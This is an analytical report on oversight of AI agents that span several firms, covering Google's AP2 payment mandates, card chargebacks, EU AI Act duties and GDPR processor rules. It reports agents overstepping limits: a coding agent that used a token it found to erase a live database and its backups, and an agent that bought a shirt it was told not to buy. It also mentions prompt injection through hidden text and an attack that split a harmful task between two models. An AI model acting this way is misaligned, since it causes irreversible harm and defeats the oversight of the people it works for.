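When an agent pays by card, companies outside the sale can refuse the payment, and the cardholder's bank can sometimes recover the money afterwards. No outside company can block or reverse the income checks that bank A sends to B. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed proof of what a person has allowed an agent to buy. Google introduced it in September 2025 as an extension of A2A. Nicastro's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2* lists more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal.

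In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) plans to develop standards from AP2 and from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a record of what users have authorised agents to do. The current version of AP2 appears to be 0.2, a pre-release number according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

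AP2 calls its signed permissions mandates, and version 0.2 changed their names. The first version had an Intent Mandate for purchases made in the person's absence, a Cart Mandate for purchases the person approves on the spot, and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular order.

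### A toner order with nobody present

Suppose bank A's office manager wants the bank's purchasing agent to buy 20 toner cartridges for the branch printers, for at most €2,000, while she is travelling. Under the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase could go as follows.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable products, quantities and sellers. The Payment Mandate sets a maximum amount and names the sellers and the company card.
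2. The manager reads both on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, and approves them with her fingerprint. The surface signs them. Both include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and normally an expiry time.
3. The agent contacts the merchant's agent and puts together an order. The merchant signs a checkout that states the products and the price.
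4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, which ties it to this order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks them and asks its payment processor to collect the money. The processor verifies that the token belongs to this order, and the card issuer approves or declines the payment.
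7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2 needs this many signatures because it treats every agent as a potential attacker. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet reliably prevent attackers from misdirecting agents with hidden text. Ordinary code therefore has to carry out the checks, even at a firm that otherwise uses an agent.

| Party | What it can see | How it can stop the order | Until when |
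|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | The limits she approves | Refuse to sign, or withdraw the mandate if the agent's provider offers this | The agent uses the mandate |
| Credential provider | Amount, seller, card and payment limits | Withhold the payment token | It releases the token, though it may still invalidate it later |
| Merchant | Products, price and product limits | Reject the mandate or ask for the manager | It completes the checkout |
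| Payment processor | The token and the Payment Mandate | Refuse to process the payment | It processes the payment |
| Card issuer | The payment request, perhaps with a signal that an agent is buying | Decline, or require the cardholder to confirm | It approves the payment |

The split is deliberate, so that the bank doesn't have to tell its card issuer what it buys. The two halves are combined only in a dispute. The split also means that the companies on the payment side can detect a wrong price or seller, but not a wrong cartridge.

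The manager's own power to stop the order is the least certain. AP2 recommends that the agent's provider give users a way to manage active mandates, but doesn't require it. If she signed the mandate in a separate wallet app, the specification doesn't cover managing it from that app. She could ask the issuer to block the card, but that would also stop every other purchase on it.

If the merchant can't tell whether the order meets her limits, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and she then has to approve the final order herself. A merchant must also treat any type of limit it doesn't recognise as failed, which is the opposite of A2A's default for unsupported extensions. AP2's rule is clearly better for oversight, because a limit that the merchant can't check stops the purchase.

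### A purchase with a person present

If the manager is available, she sees the finished order, with its exact products and price, and approves the closed mandates directly. The agent has no authority to complete a purchase by itself in this case. If she will be absent, she approves only the limits in advance, and the agent decides which order satisfies them. The merchant, credential provider and issuer can refuse the purchase in both cases.

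Recent products and consumer attitudes favour the first arrangement. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers. Users approve each purchase with a biometric check, and the wallet asks again if a key detail changes. A survey in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Google's documentation still says fully delegated purchases are for the "near future", and its sample agents use mock payment providers. The procedure for absent buyers is therefore mostly a design, and there is little public evidence of how it performs.

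### A valid mandate for the wrong cartridges

The bank's printers take T40 cartridges. The T40X looks similar but doesn't fit. When the agent drafts the Checkout Mandate, it wrongly concludes that both will work and lists both as acceptable. The manager recognises the brand and approves. Two days later the T40X is cheaper, so the agent orders 20 at €85 each, or €1,700 in total.

Every check succeeds because the product is on the list, the seller is allowed and the amount is below €2,000. The merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the bank cannot use the product.

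The mandates and receipts can prove that the manager accepted the T40X, that the merchant offered it and that the bank paid €1,700. They don't record that she wanted toner for the branch printers. In AP2's first version, the Intent Mandate could include a plain-language statement of how the agent understood the request, which might have exposed the error. Version 0.2 defines limits on products and sellers, but none for a purpose such as "fits our printers". The agent provider's logs may be the only record of the original request.

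Aashis Luitel makes a related criticism in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all hold accurate records, yet nothing links the charge to the task. AP2 would prevent the simplest form of this, because a merchant that requires a mandate would refuse an agent without one. But if the user had signed an open mandate for shirts the week before, it might still be valid. The merchant would see that mandate but not the instruction not to buy, which would stay with the agent's provider.

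Even a complete record would not determine who should pay for the toner. The first version of AP2 listed two kinds of "mispick" in a table of common disputes. In one, the user approved a final cart containing the wrong item, and in the other, the agent bought something that violated the signed mandate. The T40X order fits neither, since the manager never saw the final order and the agent stayed within her limits. The table was only guidance, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* says the mandates can serve as evidence but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes out of scope.

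In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. Such a chain would help the bank show that its agent had misunderstood the request, but the merchant could still argue that it had sold what the mandate allowed.

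### Limits, narrower mandates and card disputes

AP2 relies on limits to cap the financial damage from an agent's bad choices, so the protection depends on how the manager sets them. If she lets the agent reorder toner weekly for up to €2,000 per order, it could spend €104,000 in a year. A total budget of €10,000 would stop it after five orders at that maximum. Limits on repetition would also help with CommBank's agent that books 100 flights in two minutes. Unless an open mandate allows repeat purchases, AP2 forbids an agent to use it for a second order before it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers and payment networks may reject such duplicates but don't have to, so an attacker who controls the agent might get some through.

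A narrower mandate can prevent the mistake. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* contrasts an order for one item from one seller under $200 by Friday with "find me something good". If the manager had allowed only the T40, the merchant would have rejected the T40X. But she would have needed to know the right model, and finding it was part of the agent's job. A very narrow mandate also fails when the product sells out. For routine supplies, a list of models that someone has already checked seems a reasonable compromise.

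The remaining protection is the card dispute. A cardholder complains to the card issuer, which can credit the amount and reclaim it from the merchant's bank through the card network. That bank takes the money from the merchant, which can contest the claim with evidence. A buyer can use this reversal, called a chargeback, to undo an agent's purchase without the merchant's agreement if the complaint fits one of the network's categories.

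The toner order probably doesn't. If the bank claims that the goods differ from their description, the merchant can produce the listing and the mandate, both of which list T40X. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a guide to using AP2 with a common checkout standard, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business, meaning the seller, and it would do so here. The bank would have to rely on the merchant's returns policy or on its own contract with the agent's provider.

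Card rules are also changing in ways that are hard to predict. According to Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does. Visa does not explain how issuers should apply this in a dispute. A few months earlier, Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) reported that Visa's promise of zero liability for unauthorised charges also covered purchases by agents. The two positions are compatible for the toner, which the manager authorised, but they are harder to reconcile when an agent exceeds its limits.

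American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges that a registered agent causes by mistake. This promise comes closest to covering the toner order, but it is unclear whether a purchase within the mandate would count as a mistake.

Merchants worry about unjustified disputes. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, warns that consumers who merely dislike an agent's choice may claim that the goods did not arrive as agreed. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, allows disputes on that ground, and in practice the merchant bears the loss if the buyer wins. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent platform by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

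The threat of chargebacks gives merchants a reason to query a doubtful order. In the main Western markets, Visa's monitoring programme applies to a merchant whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5% of its online sales. The company whose agent chose the wrong product has no such incentive, because card network rules don't make agent platforms liable for chargebacks. This seems backwards, since only the platform can improve the agent.

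### Blocking and reversal beyond card payments

Card payments work between strangers because contracts connect everyone involved. The bank has a contract with its card issuer, the merchant has one with its own bank, and both follow the network's rules. The office manager can therefore dispute a payment to a merchant she has never dealt with. The lending officer has no comparable route to C.

The merchant is also responsible for its suppliers. If a wholesaler ships empty boxes, the bank disputes the payment with the merchant and doesn't need to know about the wholesaler. B could take responsibility for C in the same way, but no equivalent of a card network would force B to pay.

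An intermediary can only block errors it can test for. A card issuer just compares an amount with a limit, but a company placed between B and C would have to notice that a payslip covered two weeks instead of a month. Money is also unusually easy to return. A refund of €1,700 would undo nearly all the harm from the toner order, while correcting an applicant's income after a refusal may come too late to help.

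Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegating a mandate from one shopping agent to another. If the bank's agent passed the toner order to a procurement company's agent, the two firms would need their own arrangement to show that the manager's permission covered the second agent. EMVCo, the technical body for card standards, has released a draft framework that might help. According to PYMNTS, it proposes services that would let the companies in a card payment retrieve and manage what the consumer authorised, before and after the purchase.

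Companies have weaker rights to reverse a purchase than consumers do. Regulation Z mostly exempts credit for business purposes, and the EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase applies only to consumers. The card networks' own dispute rules generally cover company cards, but otherwise a business depends on its contracts. For this reason, some proposals include cooling-off periods between firms. Consumer law is also unsettled when agents are involved. The UK Treasury's consultation on agent payments closed in October 2026, and Chargeflow reports that the government had not responded by mid-November.

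Whether a purchase can be reversed depends as much on the payment method as on the buyer. AP2 also allows payments that send money directly to the merchant, and Google plans to support instant bank transfers such as Brazil's PIX. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a sender who has simply bought the wrong thing usually needs the recipient's agreement to get the money back. Payments in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency, have no chargebacks by default. The same signed mandate can therefore lead to either a reversible or an irreversible purchase. The bank can control which by allowing only its company card in the open Payment Mandate.

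Many companies instead pay by invoice after delivery, so they can inspect the goods before paying. This would protect the bank if the merchant sent the wrong cartridges, but the bank would still owe money for the T40X order because its own agent placed it.

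## The EU AI Act: who must oversee a chain of several firms

Bank A has no contractual route to C like the one card networks provide, but legislation could give each firm a duty instead. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, requires human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

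Bank A's loan agent clearly belongs in this category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it would still belong there if the lending officer approved every decision, because the classification depends on what a system is for. It is less clear whether the agents of B and C, which supply the income figure, are also part of the high-risk system.

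### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

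The amending law attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. If a firm puts a high-risk system into service before the start date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but banks have no such deadline. If bank A starts its loan agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the oversight duties might never apply to it. The Act does not make clear whether a change of payslip reader, or a move to D's next model, would count as a significant change, and the bank might not hear of either.

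There is little official guidance on agents. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that mention agents in a passage on systems with several parts. The guidelines aren't binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In a footnote, the Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which divides responsibility among the firms behind an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that another set of guidelines has specific wording on agents, but those guidelines cover the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI.

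### What providers and deployers must do

The Act assigns most duties to two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). A deployer uses a system under its authority for non-personal purposes. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that one firm can be both. Bank A is both, because it built the loan agent it uses.

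| Ability | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| See | Build in automatic logging (Article 12); explain the system's limits in its instructions (Article 13); let overseers notice anomalies (Article 14) | Monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Stop | Let overseers interrupt the system (Article 14) | Assign people with the competence and authority to do so; suspend use if the system may present a risk (Article 26) |
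| Undo | Let overseers override or reverse an output (Article 14) | No separate duty to repair the effects |

Each of these duties covers less of the chain than the lending officer would need. *Article 26*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires the bank to keep the logs its system generates only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the bank does not control C's logs. These articles also do not require the firms to link their logs with a common identifier such as loan-7314.

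The instructions required by Article 13 are meant to pass knowledge from the firm that made a system to the firm that uses it. In the loan example, the bank's developers give them to its lending department, but C has the knowledge the officer lacks. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about them, but this duty doesn't require it to name B or C.

Under Article 26, financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. How closely bank A must watch its suppliers therefore depends partly on banking rules such as DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Article 26's rule for financial institutions refers only to monitoring, so the duty to suspend a risky system probably still applies to banks directly.

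### Whether B's agent belongs to the bank's system

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt "the high-risk AI system". This duty is easy to meet if the system ends at the bank's own servers, but harder if it includes B and C.

**B's agent as a component.** The draft guidelines support treating the three agents as one system. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would classify the combination as a whole, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. It explicitly includes agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Horion, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls this "a particularly helpful signal". The loan example fits this description well, because the bank's agent bases its decision on the income that B reports, and B takes its figures from C.

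The bank would then be the provider of the combined system, since it puts the combination into service for its own lending. It would have to design a stop function for the whole system and, as deployer, assign someone such as the lending officer to use it. But the guidelines address only whether a combination is high-risk, not how one firm should oversee parts that run on other firms' servers. If B serves ten banks, its agent would belong to ten systems with ten providers, and B would need a way to halt one bank's checks without interrupting the other nine.

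**B's agent as a separate high-risk system.** B offers its agent under its own name, so B is itself a provider. Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An agent that B advertises as an income check for lenders is probably high-risk. B could object that the agent performs only a narrow procedural task and is therefore exempt under Article 6(3). The draft guidelines limit that exemption to functions that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence the decision. An income check may not meet the second condition, because a wrong income figure can lead a lender to refuse an applicant.

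B also can't avoid the rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. According to the European Commission, a provider that does so remains subject to the rules if its examples or marketing promote those uses.

On this reading, B must give its agent a stop function, and the bank, as the deployer of B's agent, must assign someone to use it. This would give the lending officer more control than A2A, which lets B's agent decline a request to cancel. B would also have to describe the known limits of its agent's payslip reading. If B discovered that its agent no longer met the Act's requirements, Article 20 would require it to correct the fault and inform the bank. Today B need not tell the bank about such a fault unless its contract or another law requires it.

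The bank can also become the provider of an agent that B made. Article 25(1) makes a firm the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The bank would do this if B designed its agent for landlords who check tenants' incomes and the bank used it for loans. A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one, although in the latter case a contract may allocate the duties differently.

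B would then normally have to help the bank. Since the Omnibus, the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. B may still protect its trade secrets. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system.

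Under this exception and the draft guidelines, the duty to help applies in few cases when a firm changes an agent's purpose. If the maker of a general-purpose agent doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the agent may count as high-risk from the start, in which case its maker is already the provider. A maker that does rule them out has no duty to help. The duty matters mainly for makers that described some other specific use and didn't exclude lending, and for makers of agents that were already high-risk when another firm rebranded or modified them.

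B might argue that its agent is an outside service that sells an income figure, much as a credit bureau sells a report, and that how it produces the figure is its own concern. The figure would then be input data for the bank's loan agent, and the bank would not be using B's AI system. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as they control it. The bank would provide a stop function for its own agent and staff to operate it, but B would not need to provide either.

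This argument works best if people at B or fixed code check the payslips. It is weak if B sells the product to banks as an AI agent. It also wouldn't free B of every duty, because the Act's rule on supplier agreements covers services as well as AI systems. Data protection law may add duties for a firm whose figure determines the outcome.

| How the Act treats B's agent | Who must provide a stop function | Who must staff it | Does a duty reach C? |
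|---|---|---|---|
| Component of the bank's system | Bank A, for the combination | Bank A | Possibly, as a supplier to the bank's system |
| High-risk system of its own | B for its agent, bank A for the loan agent | Bank A | Yes, as B's supplier |
| Made for another purpose, used for loans by the bank | Bank A, as the new provider | Bank A | Possibly, as a supplier |
| Outside service | Bank A, for the loan agent only | Bank A | Probably not |

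The first two readings can both be correct, since an agent can be high-risk by itself and also be part of a larger high-risk system. This seems the most likely result for a company that markets income checks to banks. Whichever reading a regulator chooses, the person who can press the stop button works for the bank. B would have to assign its own overseer only if C's agent were itself high-risk, because B would then be that agent's deployer.

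### Written agreements with C and D

The Act reaches suppliers mainly through Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this brings in suppliers that otherwise have no role under the high-risk rules, and that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

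If B's agent is high-risk, B and C must make such an agreement. The text is less clear if only the bank is the provider. It covers a third party that supplies something "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system" and doesn't limit this to direct suppliers. Taken literally, the bank would need an agreement with C, a company it has never heard of. Under a more workable interpretation, the bank would make an agreement with B, which would have to obtain from C whatever the bank needs. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 could settle this. The interpretation matters because the Omnibus made breaches of this rule subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

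To address the misread payslips, a good agreement would require C to test its agent on every payslip format, report errors within hours and stop processing one bank's documents on request. The Act doesn't prescribe these terms. It only requires enough cooperation for the provider to meet its own duties, so a bank that interprets its oversight duty narrowly can accept a weaker agreement. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, may publish voluntary model terms, which could help small firms with little bargaining power.

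C might try to claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Its case is stronger than B's, because its agent turns unstructured data into structured data, which a recital of the Act gives as an example of such a task. But under the draft guidelines, a module would not qualify if the system it belongs to influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. C cannot know whether the exemption applies until B tells it what the figures are for.

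Under an exception for open-source suppliers, a third party that publishes a tool, service, process or component under a free and open-source licence does not need a written agreement with the providers that use it. If C had published its payslip reader and B ran a copy on its own servers, B would have no agreement with C but could read the logs, repair the fault and switch the reader off, so the exception does little damage to oversight in that case. The exception probably wouldn't cover C if C used open-source code to run a commercial service, which is the arrangement in the loan example. A broader exemption in Article 2, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems.

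General-purpose AI models do not qualify for the open-source exception in Article 25(4), and the Omnibus added models to the things a supplier agreement must cover. D therefore needs an agreement with B if B's agent is high-risk. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, separately requires D to document its model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build systems on it. B and C would receive this documentation, but the bank would not unless its own agent also used the model.

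The bank couldn't learn from these documents that B and C depend on the same model. Article 53 also doesn't require D to watch or stop individual income checks. This is reasonable, since D can't tell from its traffic that a payslip has the wrong pay period. But the only company that can see both B's and C's accounts therefore has no oversight duty towards the applicant.

### If the bank stops its agent and C carries on

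Suppose C has a ten-minute backlog when the lending officer presses the stop button. The loan agent stops making decisions, but about 100 income checks are still under way at B and C. If the high-risk system is only the loan agent, the bank has halted it and met the requirement, but if the system includes all three agents, part of it is still running.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page may allow this. It requires a procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", and it defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. While the loan agent is paused, C's figures can't cause a refusal. C may process some payslips that nobody needs any more, but this privacy concern is much smaller. A regulator could reasonably accept that state as safe.

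The stop function has to remain safe when the agent restarts. By then, 100 income figures may be waiting, about five of them from the format that C misreads. If the loan agent uses them, the officer has only postponed the wrong refusals. A proper stop function would set unfinished checks aside for a person, or repeat them once C has repaired the fault.

The result changes if another firm's agent takes the last step. Suppose B's agent also reports refused applications to a credit register on the bank's behalf. Pausing the loan agent would not stop the reports already in B's queue, and each could damage an applicant's chances with other lenders. The bank would need a stop control that also works on B's queue, or it would have to send the reports itself. The bank can test its stop control by checking whether any agent still running after the officer presses the button can affect an applicant.

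The bank has no switch on C's servers because it never asked B to arrange one, though C could offer it without much difficulty. The bank might argue that it can't build the switch itself and that Article 14 requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible", but a regulator would have little reason to treat a missing contract term as a technical impossibility.

A stop button also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The refusal rate alone would not reveal the misread payslips, but the bank's staff could compare a daily sample of the original payslips with the incomes B reports. This check needs no cooperation from B or C, and it may be the most useful measure that Article 14 would lead the bank to adopt.

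### Whether the Act's roles suit agents that choose their partners

Scholars and policy researchers disagree about whether the Act can handle such chains. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that it already covers agents in principle. The Act does not define an agent, which they regard as a deliberate choice to regulate systems by function. An agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, and its legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The Future Society, a think tank, takes a layered view in which the model supplier, the system provider and the deployer each handle the risks they are best placed to control.

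The advantage of this approach is that a bank can't shed its duties by adding companies to the chain. Nannini and colleagues say a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. To complete one, the bank would have to ask B where the payslips go, and it would learn about C. If B refused to answer, the bank could not finish the inventory and should look for another supplier. They also argue that agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the high-risk requirements.

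Supporters of the existing roles don't think the detailed rules are adequate. Nannini and colleagues quote The Future Society's conclusion that the planned technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They also found that the AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents as of early 2026, about a month before the Commission's drafts appeared.

Nugteren argues in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief from the Quebec AI institute Mila, that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control, and that this assumption fails when agents of different providers interact. Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Article 72 requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but no mechanism exists for combining their findings. Nor is there one for combining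 incident reports. Suppliers of the most powerful models report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems to national authorities, each from its own logs. After the payslip fault, the bank might report an unusual number of refusals and D might report normal traffic.

Two experiments support the brief's case to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues, whom Nugteren cites, found that the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs. The complete logs were available in these cases, so separate companies with partial logs would probably do worse. Jones and colleagues obtained vulnerable software in 43% of cases by combining two AI models, compared with under 3% using either model alone. This is weaker evidence about honest companies because the experiment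 studied an adversary who deliberately split a harmful task between the models.

The objection is strongest when an agent chooses its partners while it works. Suppose B's agent finds C's queue full, discovers company E's payslip reader through its agent card and sends the next payslip there half a second later. B has no time to test E's agent or negotiate a written agreement. Nugteren acknowledges that no provider can test its system against every possible partner, but adds that as such interactions become common, firms will find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

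For high-risk uses, though, the Act seems to restrict this kind of choice more than the choice makes the Act fail. B could let its agent choose among ten payslip readers that B has already tested and signed agreements with. B would lose little, since reading payslips doesn't require an agent B hasn't vetted. Publicly advertised agents are still rare, so few companies probably depend on finding partners this way yet.

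The Act deals less well with harm that no single system causes. Suppose all ten banks that B serves receive the same wrong incomes. An applicant whom bank A refuses may apply to four others and be refused each time. Under the draft guidelines, each bank's loan agent forms a high-risk system together with B's and C's agents, but no bank has to check whether other banks are refusing the same person. B could notice the pattern if its agent counted as high-risk and B monitored it across all its customers. If B succeeded in presenting itself as an outside service, nobody would have a duty to do that monitoring.

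Some researchers would therefore classify agents by how they behave as well as by what they are for. Nugteren describes a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues to treat any highly autonomous agent as high-risk. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent acts unprompted and how sensitive its tools are, such as whether it can move money or only search the web. These criteria would cover many agents that Annex III misses. They might not cover C's agent, which acts only when B sends it a payslip and has no access to money, yet feeds wrong incomes into loan decisions.

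## The firm that receives the request: what it owes and what it may refuse

Company B is the only firm in the loan example that deals with both the bank and C. The AI Act may make B a provider with duties to the bank, but not before December 2027. Data protection, contract and consumer law already apply, and they settle some matters that A2A leaves open, such as whether B may keep C's name from the bank. B also has to be careful with requests, because its agent can access data that a caller cannot.

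### The confused deputy

Suppose B serves ten banks and, to save effort, keeps a standing token for each bank's document server. Bank F's agent requests an income check and supplies a file reference that points to a payslip on bank A's server. B's agent has a valid token for that server, so it fetches the payslip and reports the income to F. B identified F correctly, and A had authorised B to read from its server, but nobody had authorised F to learn that income.

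Engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory that also held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

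AI agents make the problem harder to contain. A programmer can write fixed software that attaches the right customer's permission to each operation, but B's agent infers its task from text and attachments, and a payslip could contain hidden instructions to open other files. The safest remedy is for B's agent to hold no standing tokens and use only the permission that arrives with each request. With token exchange, B's agent would have to present F's token to bank A's authorisation server, which would refuse it.

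B can check who is calling and whether that caller may request a given file, but not what the file is for. If a bank employee uses the loan agent to look up a neighbour's income, the request looks like any other. B could require an application number and a stated purpose with every request. This would leave evidence if the employee lied, but it would not reveal the lie at the time.

A valid credential also doesn't show that the caller's own firm approved the action. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found a token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to erase the storage volume containing the live database, along with the backups. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit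 safety rules, but the cloud provider could not know them, and its platform did not require a second confirmation. A receiving firm that can't see its callers' internal rules can still require a person to confirm any irreversible action.

### When B's figure decides the loan

In the EU, B might be legally responsible for the refusal itself. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, named OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

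OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which took no action, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws.

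In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit-scoring firm itself makes an automated decision under the GDPR if its customer "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender made the decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated.

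The same gap exists in the loan example. The bank's agent refuses applicants whose income is too low, nobody at the bank reviews the refusal, and only B and C know how a payslip became a monthly income of 1,200 euros. But the court ruled on a prediction about a person's behaviour, whereas B reports a figure that should match a document, and the bank combines that figure with other facts, such as the size of the loan. B is therefore probably not the decision-maker under the judgment if it only reports the income shown on a payslip. The case against B would be much stronger if its agent estimated a stable income from irregular payslips, or told the bank whether an applicant could afford the loan.

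If the judgment did apply, B would have to explain the logic of its check to applicants and usually let them contest the result with a person at B. That person could compare the payslip with C's figures and would probably notice the two-week pay period at once. B could not refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that a firm must submit disputed secrets to an authority or a court, which weighs them against the person's right to know.

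A US lawsuit uses a similar argument. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes discrimination claims against Workday over its tool for screening job applicants. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers that used it, which could make Workday directly liable. The court has only agreed to hear the case, so its decision is weaker authority than the SCHUFA judgment.

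### Acting on the bank's instructions

SCHUFA collects its own data and decides how to use it, which makes it a "controller" under the GDPR. A "processor" handles personal data on a controller's behalf. B looks more like a processor, since it receives the payslips from the bank and uses them only to answer the bank's requests. The bank would then remain the controller and be responsible for the automated decision. If B also used the payslips to improve its agent for other customers, it would become a controller for that use.

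Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the bank and B, and sets much of its content. B may process the payslips only on documented instructions from the bank. It must keep them secure, help the bank respond to applicants who exercise their rights, delete or return the data when the work ends, and allow audits. If B believes an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the bank immediately.

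B also needs the bank's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The contract in the loan example gives general authorisation by letting B use subcontractors, but B must still tell the bank about any processor it plans to add or replace, early enough for the bank to object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, concluded in October 2024 that controllers should have the names and contact details of all their processors and sub-processors readily available. So if B is a processor and the bank does not know about C, that is probably a breach of the GDPR. The same applies to D if B and C send payslip text to D's model.

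This rule also limits an agent that picks its partners while it works, because B would have to tell the bank about each new payslip reader before sending that reader anything.

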